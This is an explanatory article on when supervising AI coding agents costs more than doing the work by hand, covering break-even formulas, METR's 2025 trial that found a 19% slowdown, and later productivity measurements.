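# When supervising an AI agent costs more than doing the work yourself

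## The costs of delegating a task, and when delegation pays

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools, for example by editing files and running programs. The best-known agents in software development are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow in which 31% of developers used agents, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did.

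A person who delegates a task to an agent still has to write the instructions, wait for the result, check it and fix what is wrong. Supervision cost is the total of this effort, including verification, which means checking whether the output is correct. Delegation saves effort only if the supervision cost is lower than the effort of doing the task by hand. Developers already make this comparison. Of the 203 whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, 59% said they work without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% said they do so when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task. Still, 83% reported that agents lightened their workload. Half of the sample reported a lighter workload but also rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

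### From instruction to merged code

Developers keep a program's code in a repository, a shared store with one main version. To change the program, a developer usually works on a separate copy, called a branch, and then opens a pull request (PR), a proposal to merge the changes into the main version. A pull request is like a manuscript with tracked changes that a second editor reads before it goes to print. According to *Pull requests*, a guide from the code-hosting site GitHub, a reviewer sees the discussion, the results of automated tests, a line-by-line display of the changes, and any approvals still missing. In code review, a colleague reads the changes, comments on particular lines, and approves the request or asks for revisions. The purpose, according to GitHub's *About pull requests*, is to catch bugs before they reach the main version, improve the changes together, and keep a record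 of what changed and why.

Code review already took developers a lot of time before agents arrived. Earlier studies cited in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) found that developers spend 10–15% of their time on it, and that those at Google spend an average of about 60 minutes getting a change from submission to merge.

Suppose a developer wants to add an export button to a sales report. She describes the change in writing and assigns it to GitHub's Copilot agent. The agent creates a branch, opens a draft pull request and requests her review when it has finished, according to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks*. Before requesting review, it explores the code, edits files, and runs tests and other automated checks, according to VS Code's *Explore Agentic Development*. She then reads the changes, tries the button and writes comments, and the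 agent revises its work.

GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* describes two more demands on human time. By default, the repository's automated workflows do not run on the agent's changes until a person allows them, because these workflows can have access to secrets. Where a repository requires approvals, approval from the person who requested the work does not count, so a colleague must also review the change before anyone can merge it.

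Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work with agents on their own tasks for about 40 minutes and asked each to draw the process as a diagram. The researchers identified seven stages. In planning, the developer sets goals and limits, often over several rounds with the agent's help. While the agent runs, the developer either monitors it or waits, and some use the wait to plan another task. The developer then reviews the result, which may mean reading the changes, running tests or trying the new feature. If something is wrong, the developer either explains the problem to the agent (teaching) or makes a manual fix. One participant chose the manual fix because "it was faster for me, so I just changed it by myself". Both routes lead back to review. Some developers add a last stage, updating the standing instructions that the agent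 will read on later tasks.

### The break-even condition

Four quantities are enough for a first calculation. Let C be the cost, in minutes, of doing the task oneself, s the time for instructing the agent and waiting for it, v the time for checking, and p the agent's success rate. Assume that checking finds every error and that the person redoes a failed task by hand. Delegation then costs s + v every time, plus C in the share 1 − p of cases in which the agent fails. It pays when

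s + v + (1 − p)C < C, or more simply, s + v < pC.

Delegating therefore costs less than doing the task oneself when the agent's success rate is above (s + v)/C, the break-even reliability. Retrying after a failure does not change this threshold, provided that each attempt has the same chance of success.

Suppose a developer could finish a task in two hours, so C = 120, and let s = 10. If checking takes 30 minutes, break-even reliability is 40/120, or 33%, so an agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still be worth trying. If checking takes 90 minutes, the figure rises to 83%. At 115 minutes it is 104%, so delegating even to a flawless agent would take her longer than doing the task herself, unless she cut the checking.

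Developers report that coding agents both save and lose them time. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a survey of technical staff at the software company JetBrains. In 91% of their evaluations of coding agents, staff said the agent had saved them time that week. When asked what had lost them time, 49% of those who gave a substantive answer named wrong or low-quality output, 21% named prompting and steering, and 18% named verification. One respondent described a point at which "time spent on prompting and reviewing exceeds the time savings".

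*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which presents an OpenAI benchmark covering 44 occupations, provides measured values of C and v. Professionals contributed tasks from their own work, and other experts compared AI output with a human's without knowing which was which. On a subset of 220 tasks, the professionals needed 404 minutes on average (C), and reviewing a model's output took 109 (v). The models needed only a few minutes, so break-even reliability was between 27% and 28%. Experts preferred GPT-4o's output to the human's in 12.5% of comparisons, well below that threshold, and a professional who tried GPT-4o first and redid its failures would have worked at 0.87 times the unaided speed. OpenAI's o4-mini, at 29.1%, roughly broke even (1.02 times), and GPT-5, at 39.0%, came out slightly ahead (1.12 times). The calculation favors the models by leaving out the time for writing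 instructions, but it also counts against them any output that was merely as good as the human's.

Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones are far above the threshold. *Management as AI superpower*, a post by the business professor Ethan Mollick on One Useful Thing, reports that GPT-5.2 tied with or beat the experts in 72% of comparisons. For a seven-hour task with an hour of evaluation, Mollick estimates an average saving of three hours. The condition above gives a larger saving of about four hours (0.72 × 7 − 1), minus the time spent writing the prompt.

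Once an agent is this reliable, further gains in reliability help less and checking time becomes the main limit. As p approaches 100%, the time a delegated task takes falls toward s + v. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives the corresponding maximum speedup, C/(s + v). This maximum is 3 in the two-hour example with a 30-minute check, and about 3.6 for GPT-5 on GDPval. OpenAI's announcement of GDPval gave a speedup of roughly 100, but that figure counts only the model's running time.

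### When checking misses errors

Checking does not find every error. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers said that problems in plausible-looking code are hard to spot, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with what agents write. Let d be the share of errors that checking finds, and L the cost of an error that nobody detects, for instance a fault that reaches customers and takes days to trace. Someone who skips the check saves v. In return, the errors that the check would have found, in a share (1 − p)d of all tasks, cost L each instead of C. Checking therefore pays only while

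v < (1 − p)d(L − C).

With v = 30, d = 0.7, L = 1,200 and C = 120, the right-hand side is 756 × (1 − p), which falls below 30 when the agent's reliability, p, exceeds about 96%.

Missed errors also make delegation less attractive. With a 30-minute check that caught every error, break-even reliability was 33%. If the same check misses three errors in ten, and each missed error adds 1,200 minutes, break-even reliability rises to 82%. The table gives the expected total for the two-hour task in minutes, again with s = 10.

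| Agent's success rate | Done by hand | Delegated and checked | Delegated, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 120 | 173 | 370 |
| 82% | 120 | 120 | 226 |
| 90% | 120 | 84 | 130 |
| 96% | 120 | 58 | 58 |
| 99% | 120 | 44 | 22 |

As an agent improves, delegating to it becomes worthwhile at 82%, and checking its work stops being worthwhile at 96%. People have a reason to supervise the agent only between those two thresholds.

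The range between the thresholds exists only if checking is quick enough, which in this example means no more than about 69 minutes. If checking took longer, the developer would do best to work by hand until the agent's reliability reached about 91%, then accept its output unchecked. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) find the same three regimes (manual work, checked delegation and unchecked delegation) in a more general model, where the worker also chooses how hard to check. In that model, too, a small change in ability can move a worker abruptly from one regime to another.

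All of this depends on p, which the person has to estimate. Lijo gives the number of faultless outputs in a row needed to establish a low error rate with 95% confidence. For the 96% threshold, the number is about 74, all on the same kind of task and checked by a method that misses no errors. At 30 minutes each, the developer would spend 37 hours checking before having good grounds to stop.

A reviewer who underestimates an AI's error rate can let many errors through. Lijo tested this with an AI model as the reviewer, on 40 short financial briefs drafted by another AI, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. The reviewer let no wrong figure through when it was told the true error rate. When it was told that the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Because the prompt stated the cost of a lookup and of a missed error,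 the experiment is poor evidence about human habits, but it does isolate the effect of misplaced trust.

People seem to follow the same logic more loosely. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee agents, adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the AI, which correspond roughly to L, v and p. They also adjusted it to their interest in the task, which is not in the formula. Some accounts suggested that people could become less careful in their checking without noticing at the time. One participant became careful again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

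### What the calculation leaves out

The formulas assume that a person's own work always succeeds. When it doesn't, only the errors that the AI adds should count against it. Lijo applies this to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which management consultants did a task that the researchers expected GPT-4 to handle badly. Consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes. Those given GPT-4 and an overview of prompting were right 60.0% of the time and took 26.2 minutes. The second group spent 11.5 fewer minutes per task but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred tasks, so using the AI saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

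A second assumption is that one person bears every cost. GitHub's approval rule breaks this assumption because a colleague does part of the checking. Agarwal and colleagues report that, of the 299 JetBrains employees who answered the question, 55% had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, and that it took them a mean of 1.6 hours a week. Among team leads the share was 73%, against 50% among others. These figures rest on the employees' suspicions and their own estimates of the hours. Still, a developer who passes on part of v will find delegation worthwhile at a lower reliability than the team as a whole would, and an undetected error may cost the employer more than it costs the worker.

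Finally, the formulas treat one task at a time. A developer who runs several agents can supervise one while another works, so she loses little time to waiting and s shrinks. Suitable tools help. Participants who used *ParallelPilot* (2026), a system for coordinating and monitoring several coding agents, completed more work in less time and expected to comfortably supervise 1.44 more agents, although most had little experience of working this way.

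A person has to check outputs one at a time, so if each check takes 30 minutes, an eight-hour day has room for 16, however many agents are running. The agents also compete for that person's attention while they work. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a person who can answer at most one question per period, so a question the agent could have settled itself may delay one that only the person can answer. A check can also cause delays, because other agents may be idle until it ends. If these delays mean that a 30-minute check in effect takes 60 minutes, and the other figures stay the same, the reliability at which checking stops being worthwhile falls from 96% to about 92%.

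## The 2025 trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers

The break-even condition is useful only to people who can estimate its quantities. Most of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they work without an agent when that is faster, but a randomized trial from early 2025 suggests that even experienced developers often cannot tell when it is. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) timed 16 developers on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. Tasks took 19% more time when the developers were free to use AI, though they thought it had saved them 20%.

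METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do, ran the trial between February and June 2025. The developers did most of the tasks in February and March, so the result applies to tools that are now almost two years old.

### How the trial worked

The participants were regular contributors to large open-source projects. The projects included scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and the main compiler for the programming language Haskell. The developers had worked on their repository for an average of five years, and the average repository was about ten years old and held 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

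Each developer first listed real work needed in the repository, such as bug fixes and new features, and split larger jobs into pieces of two hours or less where possible. The developer then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After the forecasts, the researchers flipped a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI on it. They randomized an early batch of 25 tasks differently, and excluding those gives a slowdown of 20%. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

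Developers could use any AI tools, or none, on the AI-allowed tasks, and no generative AI on the others, not even for code completion. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They used Cursor's agent on 55% of the AI-allowed tasks and its chat on 48%, so the trial covers both delegation and smaller requests for help. After finishing a task, the developer opened a pull request, made any changes the reviewer wanted, and reported the time spent before and after the review.

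Earlier field studies counted lines of code, saved changes or pull requests. These counts can rise without any more work getting done, because an AI tool may write longer code that does the same thing, and a developer may split one change into several pull requests. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by having developers define each task before a coin flip decided whether AI was allowed, then measuring how long the task took. Developers also couldn't reserve the easy tasks for AI, because they didn't know in advance which tasks would allow it.

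The forecasts also gave the researchers a measure of each task's difficulty that the coin flip could not affect. They fitted the equation

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε,

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the forecast time without AI, and ε is random variation. The percentage change in time due to AI is then e^β − 1. Including F makes a large difference here. By chance, the AI-allowed tasks were somewhat harder: developers had expected them to take 116 minutes without AI, against 106 for the rest. A plain comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34%, and the equation brings it down to 19%.

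### Forecasts, beliefs and the measured time

Besides the developers, 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts forecast the result. They had a detailed description of the trial and could earn up to $50, or in some cases $100, for an accurate forecast. The table applies each figure to a task that takes an hour without AI.

| | Change in time with AI | Time for a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 37 minutes |
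| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured | 19% more | 71 minutes |

np hard's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a short summary of the trial, reports a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown. The data are compatible with anything from almost no slowdown to a severe one, but are much harder to reconcile with a speedup of 20%, let alone 39%. In a post about how it presented the result, METR said the evidence for a gap between expectations and the measured effect was stronger than the evidence for the slowdown, and more likely to hold in other settings.

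The developers' forecast of a 24% speedup comes from their estimates in minutes for each task. The later figure of 20% comes from a single exit-survey question about how many times faster or slower AI had made the work. Because the two were measured differently, the difference between them may not mean much, but the wording of a question can hardly explain why both figures showed a speedup when AI had slowed the developers down.

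### How much of the slowdown was supervision

The developers recorded their screens as they worked. METR had 128 of the recordings labeled in steps of about ten seconds, then removed broken or unreliable ones, leaving 74 recordings that totaled 84 hours. With AI allowed, developers spent smaller shares of their time writing code and reading or searching for information. They instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it, and they were idle somewhat more often. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time on AI-allowed tasks, and waiting took about 4%.

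A task that would take 60 minutes by hand took about 71 with AI, 11 minutes more. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of those 71 minutes, or just over six minutes, and waiting took 4%, or almost three. Together they come to about nine of the 11 extra minutes, before counting any time spent writing prompts. If prompting took even 3% of the time, supervision took as much time as the whole slowdown added.

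AI also saved some time on coding and searching, so the time it added elsewhere must have been more than 11 minutes. In *Not So Fast*, Newman (2025) adjusted METR's chart for the longer duration of the AI-allowed tasks. On that reading, testing and debugging took about as long with AI as without it, idle time rose considerably, and the time spent prompting, waiting and reviewing exceeded the moderate savings on research and coding.

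Some of the idle time probably counts as supervision too. A developer who does something else while the AI works, and comes back late, loses more time than the wait itself. One participant told the researchers that he "spends time on Twitter" during waits. Another, the PhD student Quentin Anthony, says in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* that people scroll for 30 minutes while waiting for an answer that takes 30 seconds. If such breaks are common, the 4% understates the time lost to waiting.

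The recordings are not typical of the trial, so they can't give a more exact division. The labelers started with the shorter ones, and the 74 that METR kept last 68 minutes on average, whereas the average task took two hours. According to Newman, many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns are missing from the chart. Supervision took enough time to turn a modest saving into a loss on the tasks METR could examine, but the worst slowdowns may have had other causes.

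### Why developers did not stop using AI

Nobody in the trial had to use AI. A developer who noticed that it was slowing her down could have gone back to working by hand, so the average effect should have been no worse than zero. In *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, a talk on the trial, Becker (2025) says this made him initially suspect a fault in the experiment.

If the slowdown is real, the developers must have misjudged when the AI would save them time and kept giving it work that they could have done faster themselves. Over-optimism is the first of five factors that Becker and colleagues think likely contributed to the slowdown.

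The developers' judgment was good in other respects. Their forecasts correlated with the time that tasks actually took, at 0.64 for AI-allowed tasks and 0.59 for the others. They also ranked tasks roughly correctly by how well they suited AI, but overestimated the savings. AI did not slow them on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the less they expected it to save, the more it slowed them. On these figures, a developer who used AI only when expecting to save a third or more would have worked about as fast as without it, though there were few tasks at each level of expected savings.

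Such an error could survive weeks of practice because a developer does each task once and never learns how long it would have taken the other way. The developer also has to choose again whether to use AI after every failed attempt, when the time already spent can't be recovered and one more prompt seems quick. One participant "wasted at least an hour" trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the result and writing the code himself. Anthony compares the tool to a button that has a small chance of fixing everything, and says it is hard to stop pressing it. He sets himself a strict time limit whenever he tries AI on a new kind of task.

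Developers may also have accepted slower work because it was easier. Some said that tasks felt like less effort with AI, others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. A tired developer may prefer an hour and ten minutes of reviewing code to an hour of writing it. That could explain why they kept using the tools, but it doesn't explain why they thought they were faster, unless they assumed that easier work was also quicker.

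### What made the tools less useful than expected

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five and against six, and reached no clear answer on the other ten. The five likely factors are over-optimism, the developers' familiarity with their repositories, the size of those repositories, unwritten knowledge about the code, and the low reliability of the AI. Much of the evidence comes from interviews or from comparing small groups of tasks, and they warn against relying on any single piece of it.

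Developers need less time for tasks they know well, which leaves less time for AI to save. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of task in which developers rated themselves experienced, and on tasks they could complete without looking much up. One developer, writing about a specialized part of the code that he maintained, said "there is no way agent mode can do better than me". Becker points out that an expert may already know the solution and only need to type it, so explaining the task to an AI is extra work. The same developers found AI helpful outside their expertise. One, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a developer saves or shares changes) for the first time, estimated that he would have needed three more hours without it.

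Large repositories make errors more likely and harder to find. One developer reported that the AI had made "weird changes in other parts of the code", which took him time to find and remove. Another said the AI began editing unrelated parts of a file, and thought this happened because the file was so large.

A maintainer also knows much that nobody has written down. One participant described a line of code that had to stay because it preserved compatibility with older versions in an unusual case. The model had no access to this information, and he found such things very hard to convey in a prompt. A developer can either spend longer writing the instructions or keep them short and fix more of the output afterwards.

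Finally, the AI's reliability was low. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. At that rate, by the break-even condition, using AI for code that takes ten minutes to write by hand saves time only if prompting, waiting and reviewing take less than 4.4 minutes per attempt. Even accepted code needed work. Every developer reported having to modify AI-written code, 56% said they often made major changes, and 75% said they read every line.

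Part of the difficulty was the standard the code had to meet. In preliminary tests, Becker and colleagues found that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often get the core of a task right in several of these repositories without help, but typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. An automated benchmark might count such a solution as a success even though the maintainer still has to finish it.

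Becker guesses that AI may have to be right 95–99% of the time before developers accept its suggestions without much checking, but the trial did not measure this. His range includes the 96% at which checking stopped being worthwhile in the two-hour example above, although that number also depends on assumed costs.

He describes extra work that the break-even condition leaves out. Suppose the AI can do the first part of a job faster than the developer but cannot do the second. If the second part requires knowing how the first was done, the developer has to study the AI's work before continuing, and may be better off writing both parts. Judging each part separately would make delegation look better than it is.

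The developers' familiarity with the code and the size of their repositories also limit how far the result extends. Becker and colleagues say their findings are consistent with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. They expected more reliable or faster AI to help even in the setting they studied.

### Objections to the result

The trial had only sixteen developers, but three quarters of them were slower with AI, so the average does not depend on one or two people. Several other ways of estimating the effect also gave a slowdown. However, the confidence interval starts at a slowdown of only 2%, and it widened somewhat when the researchers allowed for chance in which developers took part as well as in the tasks. The participants were volunteers, many of them from METR's professional networks. Developers who rely heavily on AI may have stayed away because they would have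 had to give it up for half their tasks. The trial is therefore better evidence about these developers in these repositories than about experienced developers in general, and Becker says that a study of this size should shift beliefs only modestly.

The best-known objection is that the participants were inexperienced with the tools. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a blog post on the trial, Willison pointed out that 56% of the participants had never used Cursor, and suggested that the trial mainly measured how hard AI-assisted programming is to learn. METR had given all the participants a short training session, and 93% had used tools such as ChatGPT. Developers who already knew Cursor were slowed about as much as those who did not. Excluding up to the first eight of each developer's AI-allowed tasks also made little difference.

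The trial included too few experienced Cursor users to show whether a few hundred hours of practice would help. At first, only one participant, Anthony, had reported more than 50 hours with Cursor, and he was 38% faster with AI, according to The Pragmatic Engineer. After publication, a second participant told the researchers that he had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. He had been slower with AI, and including him brings the estimated speedup for this group to about zero.

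Nate Rush, who led the trial with Joel Becker, also replied to Willison that some earlier studies had found speedups among developers with no more experience of their tools than those in this trial, so a steep learning curve would not explain why this trial found a slowdown. He added that developers who use AI for hundreds of hours may get worse at working without it. They would then show a larger speedup even if AI had become no more useful to them, because their work with AI would be compared with slower work by hand.

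The trial may also have led developers to use AI more than they normally would. METR told them to use as much or as little as they thought would make them most productive. When METR asked them afterwards how they had used it, developers responsible for 70 of the 246 tasks described their use as normal, by Newman's count. Those responsible for 119 tasks said they had been experimenting with AI, and those responsible for the other 57 said they had used it as much as possible. Developers who reported normal use were slowed less, but they were still slower with AI than without. Becker and colleagues see no clear effect in these numbers. But for more than two thirds of the tasks, developers did not describe their AI use as normal, so the size of the slowdown is a poor guide to how much AI slowed them day to day.

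The slowdown does not seem to have happened because developers did more work on the tasks where they could use AI. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour on those tasks, and some said that AI had encouraged them to do things they would otherwise have skipped. But the difference in code could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16), and developers who said their tasks had grown were slowed less than the others, which is the opposite of what one would expect if larger tasks had caused the slowdown.

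The developers reported their own times. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% by recording length and 24% by reported time, so biased reporting is unlikely to explain the slowdown. The developers were paid by the hour and had little reason to hurry, but this applied to both kinds of task, and Becker saw no sign in the recordings that they were stretching out the work.

About 12% of the tasks had not gone through review by the end of the trial. For these, the researchers filled in the average time that developers spent on changes after review, which was 15 minutes with AI and nine without, a difference that could be due to chance. To test how much these estimates mattered, they assumed an extra hour for every unreviewed task in one condition and nothing extra in the other. The slowdown was 23% when they added the hour to tasks with AI and 14% when they added it to tasks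 without, so even an extreme error in the estimates would not remove it.

Reported times were a workable measure because most developers worked on one task at a time. This became less true with newer agents, and some developers later told METR (2026) that they worked on something else while an agent ran.

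## Attempts to repeat the measurement with newer agents

In August 2025 METR began a second experiment, as many open-source developers were adopting agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Six months later the researchers concluded that their data did not reliably show how much AI was speeding developers up. Developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, so the experiment left out many of the people and tasks that AI probably helped most.

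### The second experiment

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports data from 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. METR largely kept the design of its 2025 trial, randomly choosing which tasks developers could do with AI, but paid them $50 an hour instead of $150. Ten of the developers had been in the original trial. The other 47 came from a more varied set of projects, some of them smaller and newer.

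| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Time for a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more | 71 minutes |
| Second experiment, returning | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 49 minutes |
| Second experiment, new | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 58 minutes |

Both new intervals include zero, so neither group's result rules out a small slowdown. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected to posts that presented the 18% as proof of an 18% productivity boost. The difference between the first and second rows does not measure how much the tools improved, because six of the original 16 developers are missing from the second row, the pay had fallen, and developers had become choosier about the tasks they submitted.

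A selection effect is a bias that arises when the people or tasks missing from a study differ from those in it. Some developers stayed out of the experiment because they would have had to work without AI on half their tasks. If AI helps them more than it helps the developers who joined, the measured average benefit is too low.

In METR's survey, between 30% and 50% of participants also said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

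Leaving out a few such tasks can change the estimate a lot. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine of them take two hours each by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts her total from 38 hours to about 19. If she keeps the tenth task out of the experiment, the researchers will measure a saving of 5%. METR thinks the bias is limited because most developers and tasks were unaffected, but in this example nine of the ten tasks are unaffected and the estimate still misses almost the whole saving.

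This argument assumes that developers can tell which tasks suit AI. In the 2025 trial they roughly could, and data from the second experiment suggest the same. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated a speedup of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. These estimates cover only tasks that developers were willing to submit, so they probably understate how much AI would have sped up the tasks they withheld.

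For these reasons METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the true speedup. Unfinished tasks probably add to the bias. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers gave up on the longest ones, the remaining tasks in the no-AI group were too easy, which made AI look less useful. Some also said the quality of their work, such as how many tests they wrote, differed with and without AI, which could bias the result in either direction.

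### What a refusal to work without AI shows

A developer who refuses to work without AI presumably believes that delegating much of her work takes less time than doing it herself. She may be wrong, as the participants in the 2025 trial were, so her refusal does not prove that AI makes her faster.

She may also be comparing effort rather than time. One participant in the second experiment said that doing too much "the old fashioned way" was like crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Because walking is more tiring, a person might take the Uber even when traffic made it slower. Someone out of practice at working by hand has another reason to refuse to do it.

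The lower pay makes the refusals even harder to interpret. Suppose a developer would have done her tasks anyway, so that by taking part she loses only the extra time she spends working without AI. If she believes AI halves a two-hour task, doing one such task with AI and one without will take her three hours, instead of two if she used AI for both. At $50 an hour, she receives $150 for losing one hour. If she believes AI cuts a 20-hour task to two hours, a pair of those will take her 22 hours instead of four, and she receives $1,100 for losing 18 hours, or about $61 per lost hour. At the old rate of $150 an hour, she would have received $450 per lost hour in the first case and about $183 in the second.

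A developer is more likely to refuse if she expects a larger speedup or if the pay is lower, and the number of refusals alone does not separate the two causes. Based on its interviews and surveys, METR believes higher expectations were the main cause. It also believes, from conversations with participants, that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

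### When one person runs several agents

Even if the study had included every developer and task, the researchers would have had trouble measuring time, because participants who did other work while an agent ran found it hard to report how long each task had taken.

The same task can count as a slowdown or a large speedup depending on whether a developer reports the time from start to finish or only the time she spent working on it. For example, a task might take 80 minutes by hand. With an agent, she spends ten minutes on the instructions, does other work for the hour in which the agent runs, and then reviews the result for 20 minutes. The time from start to finish is 90 minutes, 12.5% more than by hand, but her own working time is 30 minutes, 62.5% less. Her working time is closer to the effort of delegating, though it leaves out whatever she loses by switching between tasks.

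In *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents* (2026), Amy Deng of METR tried a method that handles overlapping work and doesn't need a comparison group working without AI. She collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven METR technical staff in January 2026. She measured the human time by dividing each day into ten-minute windows and adding up those in which the person had typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if the person was using several sessions. GPT-5 then used a compressed version of each transcript to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful parts of the work without AI.

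Deng divides the second figure by the first to get a "time savings factor", which ranged from about 1.5 to about 13 across the seven people. The person with the highest factor, 11.6 on the central estimate, ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once and used Claude Code for more than 11 hours on a typical active day. He writes detailed plans and verification instructions in advance, so an agent can sometimes run for one to three hours while he starts others. His colleagues averaged between 1.05 and 1.52 main agents, with factors from 2.1 to 6.3. Seven people are too few to show that running more agents caused the larger savings, but Deng suspects it helps. Trials in which developers do one task at a time may therefore, Deng suspects, understate what AI can do for them.

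Deng describes the factor as a soft upper bound on the real gain in productivity. She compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 human ones and found that they were typically within a factor of two or three, and that most were too high. Several staff members also estimated their own speedup on particular days, and all of their answers were below her central estimate. People also use Claude Code for only part of their work. Someone who works four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings gets 2.5 times as much done over the day.

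The windows are also a rough measure of supervision. A developer who reads an agent's changes for half an hour without typing anything to it adds nothing to the total, while a one-line message can add ten minutes. Where reviews are long, the method could leave out much of the time spent checking the agent's work, which would make the factor too high.

### Why faster work is not equally more valuable

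The largest time saving Deng found in a single transcript was a factor of 196. The user had sent two messages asking the agent to evaluate 23 software tools against a specification, and GPT-5 estimated that this would have taken 785 minutes by hand. Without an agent, the user might well have evaluated only three or four of the tools, or none.

In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) use the term "Cadillac tasks" for work on which the time saved greatly exceeds the value gained. Someone who gets $50,000 off a Cadillac she would never have bought at full price gains less than $50,000. Deng cites an internal survey at Anthropic in which staff said that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened otherwise. In a sample of eight pull requests from one of her METR colleagues, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. If that work were worth nothing,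 a time savings factor of 4 would correspond to about 2.1 times as much useful work.

METR (2026) and Cunningham and Whitfill relate speed and value through an inequality. "Uplift" here means the factor by which AI multiplies a person's speed or output:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks.

Old tasks are those a person would do without AI, and new tasks are those she chooses once she has it. Uplift in value can be defined as the time she would need without AI to produce work as valuable as what she produces with it, divided by the time she spends with AI. If twice as much of the old work is worth twice as much, uplift in value is at least as large as the uplift on old tasks, because she could use AI to do more of the same work. It is no larger than the uplift on new tasks, because without AI she could produce the same value by doing those tasks more slowly.

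The two ends of the inequality can be far apart. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the working week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. If AI doesn't affect the other 90% of the week, the uplift on new tasks is 0.9 + 30 × 0.1, or 3.9. The uplift on old tasks is 1, because AI has not sped up anything the person did before. The uplift in value lies somewhere between them, and is close to 1 if the website has little value.

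Estimates based on old tasks can also be too high. METR discusses a calculation in which Claude cuts the time for a task by 80%, a fivefold speedup. The affected tasks have a weight of 0.11, so under a standard economic assumption output rises by about 0.11 × ln 5, which METR gives as around 17%. But the time savings come from conversations with Claude, which cover only the jobs people gave it. Other work in the same category may gain much less.

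Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics, PhD students and founders, about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* reports the results. To measure speed, METR asked how much longer respondents' tasks would have taken without AI. It asked three questions about value, including how many months respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the question. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figures, and was surprised that the gap was not wider.

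These are still people's own estimates of how they would have managed without AI, and such estimates were far off in 2025. Looking back to March 2025, the median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times, close to what the developers in the 2025 trial wrongly believed about their speed in the same period. The two groups are different, so some respondents may really have gained at the time, but nothing in the survey can confirm it.

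METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any subgroup. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the earlier trial, or they may have overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have had unusual views about AI. The researchers looked closely at seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. They could see public work from two of them and were confident that both had overstated their gains.

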